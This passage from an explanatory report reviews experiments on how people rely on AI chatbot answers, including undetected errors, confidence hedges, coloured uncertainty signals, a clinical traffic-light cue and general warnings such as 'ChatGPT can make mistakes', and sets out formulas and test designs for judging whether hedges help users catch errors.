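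Late feedback is also hard to connect with the answer that prompted it. A user may get a complaint in March about an answer she read in January, and by then she may have relied on dozens more. She is much more likely to hear about wrong answers she accepted than right ones she rejected. If she drops the correct answer "Canberra" from a quiz, nobody will tell her it was right. Suppose a chatbot is 85% accurate and she rejects 10% of its right answers. If she learns of every wrong answer she accepted but none of the right ones she rejected, the chatbot will seem only 76.5% accurate to her.

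An inflated impression of a chatbot's accuracy may also lead people to check less. In the earlier flight-change example, checking was worth the traveller's time only if she thought the chance of an error was above about 4%. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time but she notices only 30% of its errors, it will seem wrong 3% of the time, so she stops checking. She then notices even fewer errors, and the chatbot seems even more accurate. This loop follows from the arithmetic if people use the checking rule, which they may not.

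### How people react to errors they see

People rely less on an AI after they see it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Participants predicted whether each attempt would succeed before seeing the result, then read a summary of the tool's record. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The price was random, and they paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so they had no reason to bid more or less than the chance was worth to them.

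The average bid for a chance to use the tool was 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, that chance would be worth an average of 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, so bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Bids may also reflect dislike of risk or people's doubts about the prompts they had to write. Still, even errors that nobody could overlook reduced reliance only modestly.

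In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied confident errors specifically. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the truth. Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. For one group, however, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 incorrectly, each with a stated confidence of 70% to 100%.

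The group that saw the confident errors bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw them. Seeing five right answers given with low confidence lowered bets less. In a version of the study that varied the number of confident errors, one error lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be chance, and three lowered them by 0.8 cents.

Over the final 20 questions, people who had seen five confident errors still bet less than the comparison group, 5.3 cents instead of 6.8. They did so even though they had recovered their ability to read the AI's confidence and judged the AI correctly almost as often, 90% of the time compared with 92%.

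Participants bet on their own judgment of each answer, so someone who was sure the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents on that. A lower bet may therefore reflect uncertainty about when to believe the AI more than disbelief in it, though Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI.

In both experiments, the researchers revealed every error. The results therefore show that visible errors reduce reliance, but it is only an inference that hidden errors don't. If the apparent-accuracy formula is right, a participant who watched the tool fail five times but noticed only one failure would bid about 27 cents instead of 21, though nobody has tested this.

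### What people learn without feedback

Jones and colleagues' experiment with 420 students comes closest to directly testing whether users treat undetected errors as successes. Students who never learned the right answers followed an assistant that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right. This is good evidence that users can treat undetected errors as successes, at least over a few minutes with an assistant that gives arguments for its answers. In Park and colleagues' study, participants who missed an error also trusted the model about as much as those who had seen sound reasoning, though the study did not assign who would miss the error.

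People who get no feedback can still learn something about an adviser from how often the adviser agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) had 46 volunteers judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. After each judgment, the volunteers heard the opinion of one of four virtual human advisers, two of whom were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. Both groups gave more weight to the more accurate advisers, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups.

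Volunteers could use agreement to judge the advisers' accuracy here because the advisers' mistakes were independent of their own. Volunteers were right about 71% of the time before advice, so they would agree with an 80%-accurate adviser on about 62% of questions and with a 60%-accurate adviser on about 54%. The apparent-accuracy formula gives the same figures if a volunteer counts every disagreement as the adviser's error, since $d$ is then 71% and $f$ is 29%. The 20-point difference in accuracy becomes an 8-point difference in agreement, but each volunteer met each adviser 100 times, often enough to notice it. Few people ask a chatbot 100 questions on one subject that they have already answered themselves.

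People who judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them can judge it better by giving more weight to disagreements when they feel sure of their own answer. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found signs that people weigh AI advice this way. When people knew nothing about a model's performance, their reliance depended on how often it agreed with them on questions they felt confident about.

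Pescetelli and Yeung point out that anyone who judges an adviser by agreement will overrate one who shares her biases. On questions where the quiz writer and the chatbot tend to share a misconception, her $d$ is lower than her $f$, so the chatbot will look worse to her as it becomes more accurate.

### Evidence that complicates the formula

The formula predicts that people who accept many wrong answers will overestimate a model's accuracy, but on average, participants in Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments didn't. In one experiment, participants who received no information about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the pictures it got wrong. If they caught the AI's errors on the other 71%, and their few errors on the pictures it got right count as false alarms, the formula predicts that they would estimate its error rate at about 13%. They estimated 22%, and the true rate was 17%.

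Once people have noticed an error, they may overestimate how often errors occur, or they may have noticed errors and followed them anyway. Either way, people can accept a wrong answer without believing it.

The differences between individuals fit the formula better. In two of the three experiments in Vicente and Matute's 2023 paper, people who followed more of the AI's wrong labels also rated it more accurate, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.61. In the third, the correlation was 0.06, and in a 2026 experiment it was 0.37. But people who thought highly of the AI from the start would have followed more of its wrong labels anyway, so these correlations can't show that following the labels raised their opinion of it.

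*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) provides some experimental support. On tasks with objectively right answers, asking people to correct a system lowered both their trust in it and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system improved. The formula would explain this if the request made people notice more errors, or doubt more right answers, while true accuracy stayed the same or rose. But people may also have taken the request itself as a sign that the system needed correcting.

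Reliance sometimes grows with use, as the loop of rising trust and falling vigilance would predict. The 2023 experiment that tracked behaviour over time used an AI that was wrong one time in six. People followed its wrong label more often on the last five critical pictures than on the first five. The same happened among unwarned participants in two of the three 2026 experiments. However, most of the labels people saw in between were right, which could also explain the growth, as could tiredness. An AI that made only obvious errors might have gained as much influence, and without that comparison we can't attribute the growth to missed errors.

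### Whether trust carries from one subject to another

The quiz writer may not judge the AI separately on music and Australian history. To test whether distrust spreads between topics, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed maths and trivia questions, labelled each by type, and gave participants confident errors on only one type. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the type with errors and 0.5 cents on the other. More than half of the drop therefore carried over, although participants distinguished between the types to some extent.

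This kind of spillover would help the quiz writer, because the errors she catches about music would make her warier about history, where she catches few. Whether it helps other users depends on where the model is weak. Someone who catches many errors in their own difficult field may become needlessly suspicious of the chatbot's answers about train tickets.

Trust may also spread in the other direction, from a subject where the model does well to one where it does badly. Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't test this, but one of Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments hints at it. After the task, they asked 243 people to rate their trust in AI in healthcare from 1 to 9. Those who had worked with the simulated AI averaged 6.2 or 6.3, depending on whether they had read a warning, and those who had worked without it averaged 5.8. The assignment was random, so using an AI that was wrong on one picture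 in six seems to have slightly raised people's trust in AI in healthcare generally.

The experiment doesn't show whether the missed errors contributed to that rise or whether the AI's many correct labels alone produced it. It also compares a fictional diagnosis with medical AI in general, and participants may have thought of the two as one subject. We still lack good evidence on the case that matters most for a general-purpose chatbot, where months of sound answers about recipes and emails lead someone to accept a wrong answer about a drug.

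People may also fail to adjust for which tasks are hard for a model. Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more than errors on complex ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. An error that would make an expert doubt everything else the tool produced may seem to other users like one failure among ten.

### Testing whether a missed error changes later reliance

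Researchers studying missed errors have to hide them from participants until the end. If participants see their score after each question, the experiment measures their reaction to errors they know about, even if the paper describes it differently. Researchers also can't rely on sorting participants afterwards by which errors they caught.

Researchers can instead randomly assign people to use one of three versions of the same assistant for two weeks. One version makes no errors. Another makes several errors that almost nobody noticed in pilot testing. The third makes the same number of errors, but each contradicts something on the same page, so most people notice. Everyone then receives the same new answers, some right and some wrong, from an assistant that looks unchanged.

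If people count missed errors as successes, participants given hidden errors should rely on the new answers about as much as those given none, and more than those given obvious ones. If each participant judges one new wrong answer, the researchers need nearly 400 people per group to detect a difference between 60% and 50% accepting it. They should also ask participants to estimate the assistant's accuracy in each subject area.

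A product team can look for the same problem in its own data, without an experiment, by having specialists check a random sample of answers in each subject and comparing the results with users' ratings of those answers. If ratings are highest in the subjects where the specialists find the most errors, users are probably missing those errors, and the team shouldn't treat high ratings there as evidence that the answers are right.

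## Whether hedging an answer helps users catch its errors

A hedge could give the quiz writer a reason to check the chatbot's claim that parliament moved to Canberra in 1913. But if the chatbot also hedges when it correctly names Canberra as the capital, she still can't tell which answer to look up.

### Forms of hedge and sources of the estimate

Designers have to choose how the system estimates the chance of an error and which form it uses to show users that estimate. Any of these forms can show an estimate from any source.

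| Form | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1913" | Users read it as part of the answer | "Not sure" could mean 30% or 70% |
| Number | "1913 (43% confident)" | Users can compare answers | It may look more exact than the estimate is |
| Highlighting | "1913" in red within a paragraph | It shows which part to check | The system needs an estimate for each part |
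| Coloured signal | An orange light beside the answer | Users take it in at a glance | It doesn't show which part is doubtful |

A model's confidence can be estimated from its own probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If it gives option C in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.46, that is its confidence in C. For an open question, developers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability it gives to "true". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They also cite research in which asking a model to state its confidence gave less accurate estimates. In Sun and colleagues' study, showing users such a number made them more overconfident.

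Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence without access to its probabilities. The system asks the same question several times, with settings that let the answers vary. If seven out of ten answers are 1913, for example, the estimated confidence in 1913 is 70%. For longer answers, software has to group the ones that mean the same thing, as Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues did in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Sampling exposes errors that change from one attempt to the next but misses those the model repeats, such as GPT-5.1's errors on Deutsch and Oca's physics questions.

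A developer can also ask other models to rate the answer. This works best when those models make different mistakes from the model that wrote it. Models trained on the same mistaken web pages may all rate the wrong answer, 1913, as correct.

### Why a hedge must favour wrong answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and its users know nothing about the subject. They reject half of the hedged answers and a tenth of the others. This table uses these invented numbers to compare four ways of choosing which answers to hedge.

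| Answers with a hedge | Share of hedged answers that are wrong | Share of unhedged answers that are wrong | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% of wrong, 10% of right | 40% | 5% | 34% | 14% |
| 30% of wrong, 30% of right | 10% | 10% | 22% | 22% |
| All | 10% | – | 50% | 50% |

Only the hedge in the second row helps users tell wrong answers from right ones. Their sensitivity (d′) is about 0.7 in that row and zero in the others. But on a test that included only wrong answers, hedging every answer would score highest, because users would reject half of the errors.

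If $w$ and $r$ are the shares of wrong and right answers with a hedge, and $x$ and $y$ are the shares of hedged and unhedged answers that users reject, the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by

$$H - F = (w-r)(x-y)$$

This is zero if users ignore the hedge ($x=y$), or if the hedge appears equally often on wrong and right answers ($w=r$), however strongly users react to it. A red warning can raise $x$, but only a better estimate of whether an answer is wrong can widen the gap between $w$ and $r$.

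A well-placed hedge can also save effort. The traveller loses $200 if she acts on a wrong answer, and her checks expose 60% of errors. If each check costs her $10, checking all 1,000 answers would cost $10,000 and save $12,000, a net gain of $2,000. With the hedge in the second row, she could check only the 150 hedged answers, which would cost $1,500 and save $7,200. She would miss more errors, but her net gain would rise to $5,700.

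### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge a model's uncertainty from its answers. The 301 participants, all U.S. residents, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

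The calibration gap is the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence in them. Steyvers and colleagues measured it by comparing how far each was from the model's actual accuracy. They sorted the answers into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr|$$

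where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{conf}_m$ and $\text{acc}_m$ are the bin's average confidence and accuracy. Suppose people give half the answers a confidence of 90%, and 60% of those are right. They give the other half 50%, and 45% of those are right. The error is then 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5 percentage points. In the study, the error was much larger for people than for any of the three models. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people were overconfident in the answers.

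The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well users' confidence does. Steyvers and colleagues measured it with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.75 to 0.78, and people scored 0.59 to 0.60. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, that is a d′ of about 1.0 for the models and 0.3 for people.

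Closing the calibration gap doesn't necessarily close the discrimination gap. If a model is right 60% of the time and a user gives every answer a confidence of 60%, she is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. The discrimination gap matters more for catching errors.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some explanations were long, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, some were short, and some consisted only of the opening sentence. Participants were more confident in an answer when its wording was more certain. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single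 sentences, a difference that could be due to chance.

To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where it did. For example, they kept a rating of an "I am not sure" answer only if the model's own confidence in that answer was low. In this subset, both gaps narrowed for all three models.

Each participant saw hedges that were unrelated to the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards selected the ones that happened to match it. No participant therefore used a chatbot whose hedges consistently matched its confidence. With such a chatbot, people might learn to take the hedges more seriously. But the study included many more low-confidence answers than most users would see, so the benefit in ordinary use may be smaller.

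Even in the matched subset, participants' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who learns from a hedge that option A is doubtful still has to choose among B, C and D, and these participants seldom knew enough to choose correctly.

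Instructing a model to sound unsure can also make it invent reasons for doubt. On one physics question, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to express low confidence, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who knew some physics might have rejected the right answer because of this explanation. Adding a fixed hedging phrase to a finished answer avoids this problem.

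### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, added fixed hedging phrases to answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The 404 American participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI answers. The other three saw the same AI answers, half of them wrong. In one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The third saw no hedges.

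Participants who saw first-person hedges got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% of those who saw none. People without AI did about as well as those who saw hedges, at 74%. The hedges therefore seem to have undone most of the harm from a very inaccurate system, but they didn't make it useful.

The next table shows results separately for right and wrong AI answers. Its figures are statistical estimates from an analysis Kim and colleagues hadn't planned in advance, so small differences mean little. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong AI answer gave the right one.

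| Group and answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 33% | 12% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 44% | 8% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 52% | 11% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 33% | 5% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 48% | 17% | 0.9 |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they appeared equally often on right and wrong answers. As the formula predicts, people were more willing to reject hedged answers but no better at telling right from wrong among them than among unhedged answers in the same group.

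But the first-person group did better than the group without hedges, even on answers that had no hedge. The formula assumes that users have no other way to judge an answer, but these participants could search the web. Seeing hedges on some answers may have made them more careful with every answer. The first-person group reported doing a web search for about 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, compared with 19% in the group without hedges. These figures may be too high, because participants who saw AI answers said they had used the linked sources for about two thirds of the answers but clicked a link for only about a third.

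The experiment is often useful to designers choosing a phrase, but it provides weak evidence that first-person wording works better than impersonal wording. The first-person group was reliably more accurate than the group without hedges, and the impersonal group was not. However, the two hedged groups, at 73% and 68%, didn't differ reliably from each other in accuracy. They differed reliably only in how willing people were to use the system, which averaged 2.9 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.4 with impersonal ones, so a company that chose its wording by customer satisfaction would pick the impersonal phrase.

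People also had different ideas about why the system hedged. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought the system couldn't answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it hedged to avoid liability or to follow a rule about medical advice. Someone who takes a hedge for a legal precaution has little reason to check that answer, so anyone testing hedges should ask users what they think the hedge means.

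### Shoppers and coloured numbers

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, first measured how people handle unhedged errors. They asked 90 American online workers to imagine running a city delivery service and to choose, from each of five pairs of SUVs, the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used an AI search tool based on GPT-3.5 that gave no sources.

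The last pair included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The AI tool often gave the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the figure with the seats folded down. On that pair, 93% of people with ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with AI search. On the other four pairs, both groups did about equally well, and people with AI search took about half as long.

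Of the 51 people with AI search, 24 (47%) never received the wrong figure, often because they had worded their question differently or looked up one measurement at a time. The 47% is therefore not a detection rate. All 27 people who received the wrong figure chose the wrong vehicle, and none asked a follow-up question that might have exposed the error. A detection rate of zero out of 27 suggests a true rate below about 10% under these conditions.

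In a second experiment, with 120 people and three pairs of vehicles, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the measurements in the AI's answers according to the probability the model gave them. They used the older GPT-3 because GPT-3.5's probabilities weren't available. Numbers with a probability of 50% or less appeared in red, and one group also saw the more probable numbers in green. For a measurement such as 47.2, the colour depended only on the probability of "47".

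| Colouring | Correct choice on the hard pair |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red for low confidence | 53% |
| Red for low and green for high confidence | 58% |

Red numbers roughly doubled the share of people who chose correctly. With about 40 people per group, the advantage of red and green over no colouring could plausibly be from about 10 to 50 percentage points. The small advantage of adding green to red could be due to chance.

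The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants who began by asking the tool to compare both vehicles, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a meaningful follow-up question about the hard pair. For the previous pair, where the tool's answer was right, 5 of 24 had done so. Without colours, 2 of 19 followed up on either pair.

Asking a second question worked in this study because the researchers gave GPT-3 the true measurements for every question except the first one about the hard pair. Its errors therefore mostly appeared in red, and asking again produced the right figures. In Kim and colleagues' later think-aloud study, asking ChatGPT again seldom changed people's final answers, so a real assistant that highlights a doubtful number should link to an independent source for it.

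The experiment therefore measured the effect of hedges that were almost always in the right place, when checking was easy. Even then, more than 40% of people chose the wrong vehicle. The experiment also provides little evidence about how many right answers people would reject, because few correct numbers appeared in red.

### A chatbot that always sounds unsure

A developer who can't estimate uncertainty well might make a chatbot hedge every answer. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to their statistics study, tested such a chatbot with people learning a technical subject. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed.

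Hedging every answer would produce this pattern if it made learners rely less on all the chatbot's answers, including the right ones. They would avoid some errors but also lose some good explanations. Li and colleagues conclude that hedges need to be more credible, and that learners who stop using the chatbot need help to stay engaged in other ways. Like the statistics study, this one was quasi-experimental, so the result is tentative.

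A less wordy version of the chatbot helped learners catch errors of logic, though it didn't lead them to consult other resources more often. Steyvers and colleagues found that shorter explanations didn't improve users' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Both findings can be true because a reader can spot a logical error from the text alone, and more easily in a short answer, but shortening an answer doesn't expose an error such as a wrong year.

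### A traffic light for physicians

Qazi and colleagues had found that physicians did worse with flawed advice than with ordinary advice, and they then tested a hedge. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. This time both groups received the flawed advice, and one group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks. The second was a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on the average of three models' ratings.

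Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score averages six cases, three of which had flawed recommendations. If the cues helped only on those three, the gain there was about 15 points, and it was larger if the cues also led physicians to reject some good advice on the others. A hospital considering such a system would need separate results for flawed and correct recommendations.

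According to the registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, written before the trial began, the light would be red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models gave 100%. If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 85% and 80% would average about 87% and turn the light red. Ratings of 99%, 98% and 97% would still turn it orange.

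Under these rules, green lights may be rare, and an orange light on most correct recommendations would amount to hedging nearly everything. The light's usefulness would then depend on whether red appears mainly on flawed recommendations. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 also generated the recommendations. The deliberate errors may have been easier for the raters to spot than GPT-5.1's natural errors, which other models might share. The light could therefore be less reliable in a clinic.

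The trial can't show which cue helped, because the physicians saw either both or neither. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it was a general warning, whereas the light was a hedge. The researchers could have randomly assigned the 72 physicians to four groups of 18: neither cue, only the benchmark figure, only the light, or both. Comparing the 36 who saw the light with the 36 who didn't would have measured its average effect about as precisely as the actual trial measured the combined effect of both cues. The same is true of the benchmark figure. Testing whether each cue works better alongside the other would have required many more physicians.

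### Errors without a hedge

Every confidence estimate misses some errors. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a d′ of up to about 1.1. The next table shows how well a hedge based on such an estimate would cover a chatbot's errors if 10% of its answers were wrong. The developer controls how often the hedge appears by setting the confidence level below which the chatbot hedges.

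| Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged | Share of hedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 39% |
| 10% | 43% | 32% |
| 30% | 72% | 21% |

If the developer hedges only 5% of right answers, about 70% of errors will have no hedge. Hedging 30% of right answers means most errors are hedged too, but four out of five hedged answers will be right, and users may learn to ignore the hedge. Half-hour experiments are too short to show whether this happens.

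Users may also take the absence of a hedge as a sign that an answer is reliable. Suppose they reject 30% of wrong answers when the chatbot never hedges. Once it starts hedging, they reject 60% of the hedged wrong answers but only 10% of the unhedged ones. The chatbot must then hedge at least 40% of its errors for users to still reject 30% of wrong answers overall. That overall rate would fall to about 25% with the settings in the top row of the table and rise to 46% with those in the bottom row.

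Kim and colleagues' results show no sign of this complacency, since both hedged groups rejected unhedged wrong answers at least as often as the group that saw no hedges. But people may become complacent only after learning that hedges are useful, which they can't learn from random ones. Green highlighting carries a greater risk because it actively marks some answers as reliable. Spatharioti and colleagues arranged for few errors to appear in green, so their experiment couldn't reveal this problem. A test of green signals should include natural errors that the model makes with high confidence.

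### Right answers that users reject

Half the AI answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment were wrong, so doubting them was more useful than it would usually be. In the group shown impersonal hedges, people rejected 15 percentage points more of the wrong answers when the answers were hedged, but also 12 points more of the right ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that raises accuracy by about 2 points. If only 10% of answers were wrong and people reacted in the same way, hedging answers at random would lower accuracy on the hedged ones by about 9 points.

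By our calculation, an impersonal hedge would improve accuracy only if more than about 43% of the answers it appeared on were wrong. For a first-person hedge, which led users to reject fewer right answers, the threshold is about 26%. At these thresholds, a first-person hedge would help with either of the first two settings in the coverage table and do harm with the third, while an impersonal hedge would do harm with all three. We based the thresholds on the unplanned analysis and counted a missed error and a rejected right answer as equally harmful. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a rejected right answer, a hedge can help even when most of the answers it appears on are right.

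The two versions of Park and colleagues' paper report conflicting results for hedged wording, which suggests that wording can also affect people in ways a designer wouldn't predict.

### Testing a hedge before release

A team can check how well an assistant's hedges pick out wrong answers before recruiting any users. Specialists check a few hundred of the assistant's ordinary answers, and the team compares the share of wrong answers that would get a hedge with the share of right answers that would. If the two shares are about equal, the confidence estimate that triggers the hedge needs work, and changing the hedge's wording or colour won't fix it. The team should repeat the comparison for each subject, because an estimate that works for trivia may fail for drug doses, and again whenever the model changes.

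The user test should then randomly assign people to see no hedges, hedges placed by the estimate, or the same number of hedges placed at random. The group with random hedges shows how much of any benefit comes from making people more careful in general, as may have happened in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If hedges placed by the estimate do no better than random ones, users aren't benefiting from the estimate.

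The results should give separate rejection rates for hedged wrong answers, unhedged wrong answers, hedged right answers and unhedged right answers. A single accuracy figure can hide a loss in one category behind a gain in another. The share of wrong answers in the study should also be close to the share users will meet in practice, or the team should recalculate the overall effect using the share in practice.

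## General warnings compared with warnings for particular domains

A general warning is the same for every answer, so unlike a hedge, it doesn't require an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong. A domain-specific warning appears only for subjects in which the chatbot fails more often or does more harm, so it requires an error rate for each subject. The quiz writer might see "This assistant can make mistakes" under every reply, or "This assistant often gets historical dates wrong" only when she asks for a date. Only the warning about dates gives her a particular reason to check the date, though it would look the same if the chatbot had correctly said 1927.

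### ChatGPT's own notice

The most familiar general warning is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The student then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, that favored the other diagnosis, and could switch. Some students, chosen at random, also saw the warning displayed prominently with the explanation.

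Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The difference is in the wrong direction for a warning, but it could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true rate with the warning could be between about 8% and 32%. There was no sign of an effect, but the warning could still have nearly halved switching.

These students also relied on ChatGPT too little for a warning to make much difference. They gave its advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that its credibility was already close to the minimum. The same notice might have more effect on people like the unsure undergraduates in Jones and colleagues' study, 89% of whom switched to the model's answer. The trial also doesn't measure error detection, because the researchers wrote each case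 to fit both diagnoses, so students had no error to accept or catch.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, did use misleading text. In their first experiment, 603 American adults read either an unrelated article or one that ChatGPT had helped to write supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some saw ChatGPT's notice after the article, while others read a 174-word passage beforehand explaining why AI-generated text can be biased or false. All participants rated their agreement with claims about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information in general.

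The notice had no reliable effect on readers' trust in AI or on how much the article persuaded them. The longer passage lowered trust, but the article still persuaded readers about as much. Measuring only trust would have made the passage seem effective.

In a second experiment, with 620 people, a 301-word passage again lowered trust, but its effect on the article's persuasiveness was small and could have been chance (p = 0.07). The article persuaded people less when it was followed by a 77-word correction, which summarised criticisms of the theory and included fact-checkers' finding that some of the arguments were misleading. Readers who saw both the passage and the correction agreed with the claims about as much as people who had never read the article. But the effects of the passage and the correction didn't differ reliably, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a specific correction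 works better than a general passage.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who had become suspicious of AI still knew too little economics to find the flaws. The quiz writer has the same problem if a notice makes her wary of chatbots but she knows nothing about Canberra. A correction would help her, but a chatbot can't attach one to an error that nobody has noticed. The experiments also included no accurate article about the theory, so even if the passage had made people less persuaded, they might have been rejecting anything labelled as AI-generated.

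### A reminder after every answer

A general warning did better in an experiment that included both right and wrong advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 397 American online workers answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after reading advice from GPT-4o. Half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

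One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, because the model might not know the whole context. A third saw the advice with pink or red highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw advice that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer, and counts anyone who didn't switch to the model's answer as rejecting the advice.

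| Form of the advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.3 |
| With the reminder | 56% | 29% | 0.7 |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.4 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 63% | 42% | 0.5 |

Highlighting and implied answers led people to reject more wrong advice, but apparently more right advice too. Only the reminder reliably improved appropriate reliance, measured as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. The ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The reminder group was also the only one in which people who wrongly followed the advice gained less confidence than people who rightly followed it.

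There are reasons to be cautious about this success. Bo and colleagues compared three forms of advice with the plain form on two tasks. Even if none of them worked, six independent comparisons would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one result with p < 0.05. The logic task also had only two questions, and the reminder didn't reliably improve the ratio for the jars. When the researchers counted people as relying on the model only if they moved almost all the way to its estimate, the reminder raised the rejection of harmful advice from 68% to 79%, but the rejection of helpful advice also rose, from 53% to 61%. The second rise could be due to chance.

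Participants got a reminder to verify the advice but couldn't consult other sources. On the logic questions, they could reread the argument and perhaps find a faulty step, but rereading a claim that a jar holds 600 jellybeans is less useful. If that explains the different results, a reminder will help most where users can check an answer by reasoning about it, and it would help the quiz writer little unless it led her to check another source.

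Blanchard and colleagues report that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. They also cite the LSAT experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. But the experiment didn't measure awareness, and the reminder did change behaviour on the logic questions. The three studies better support the conclusion that a general warning sometimes helps and often has no measurable effect.

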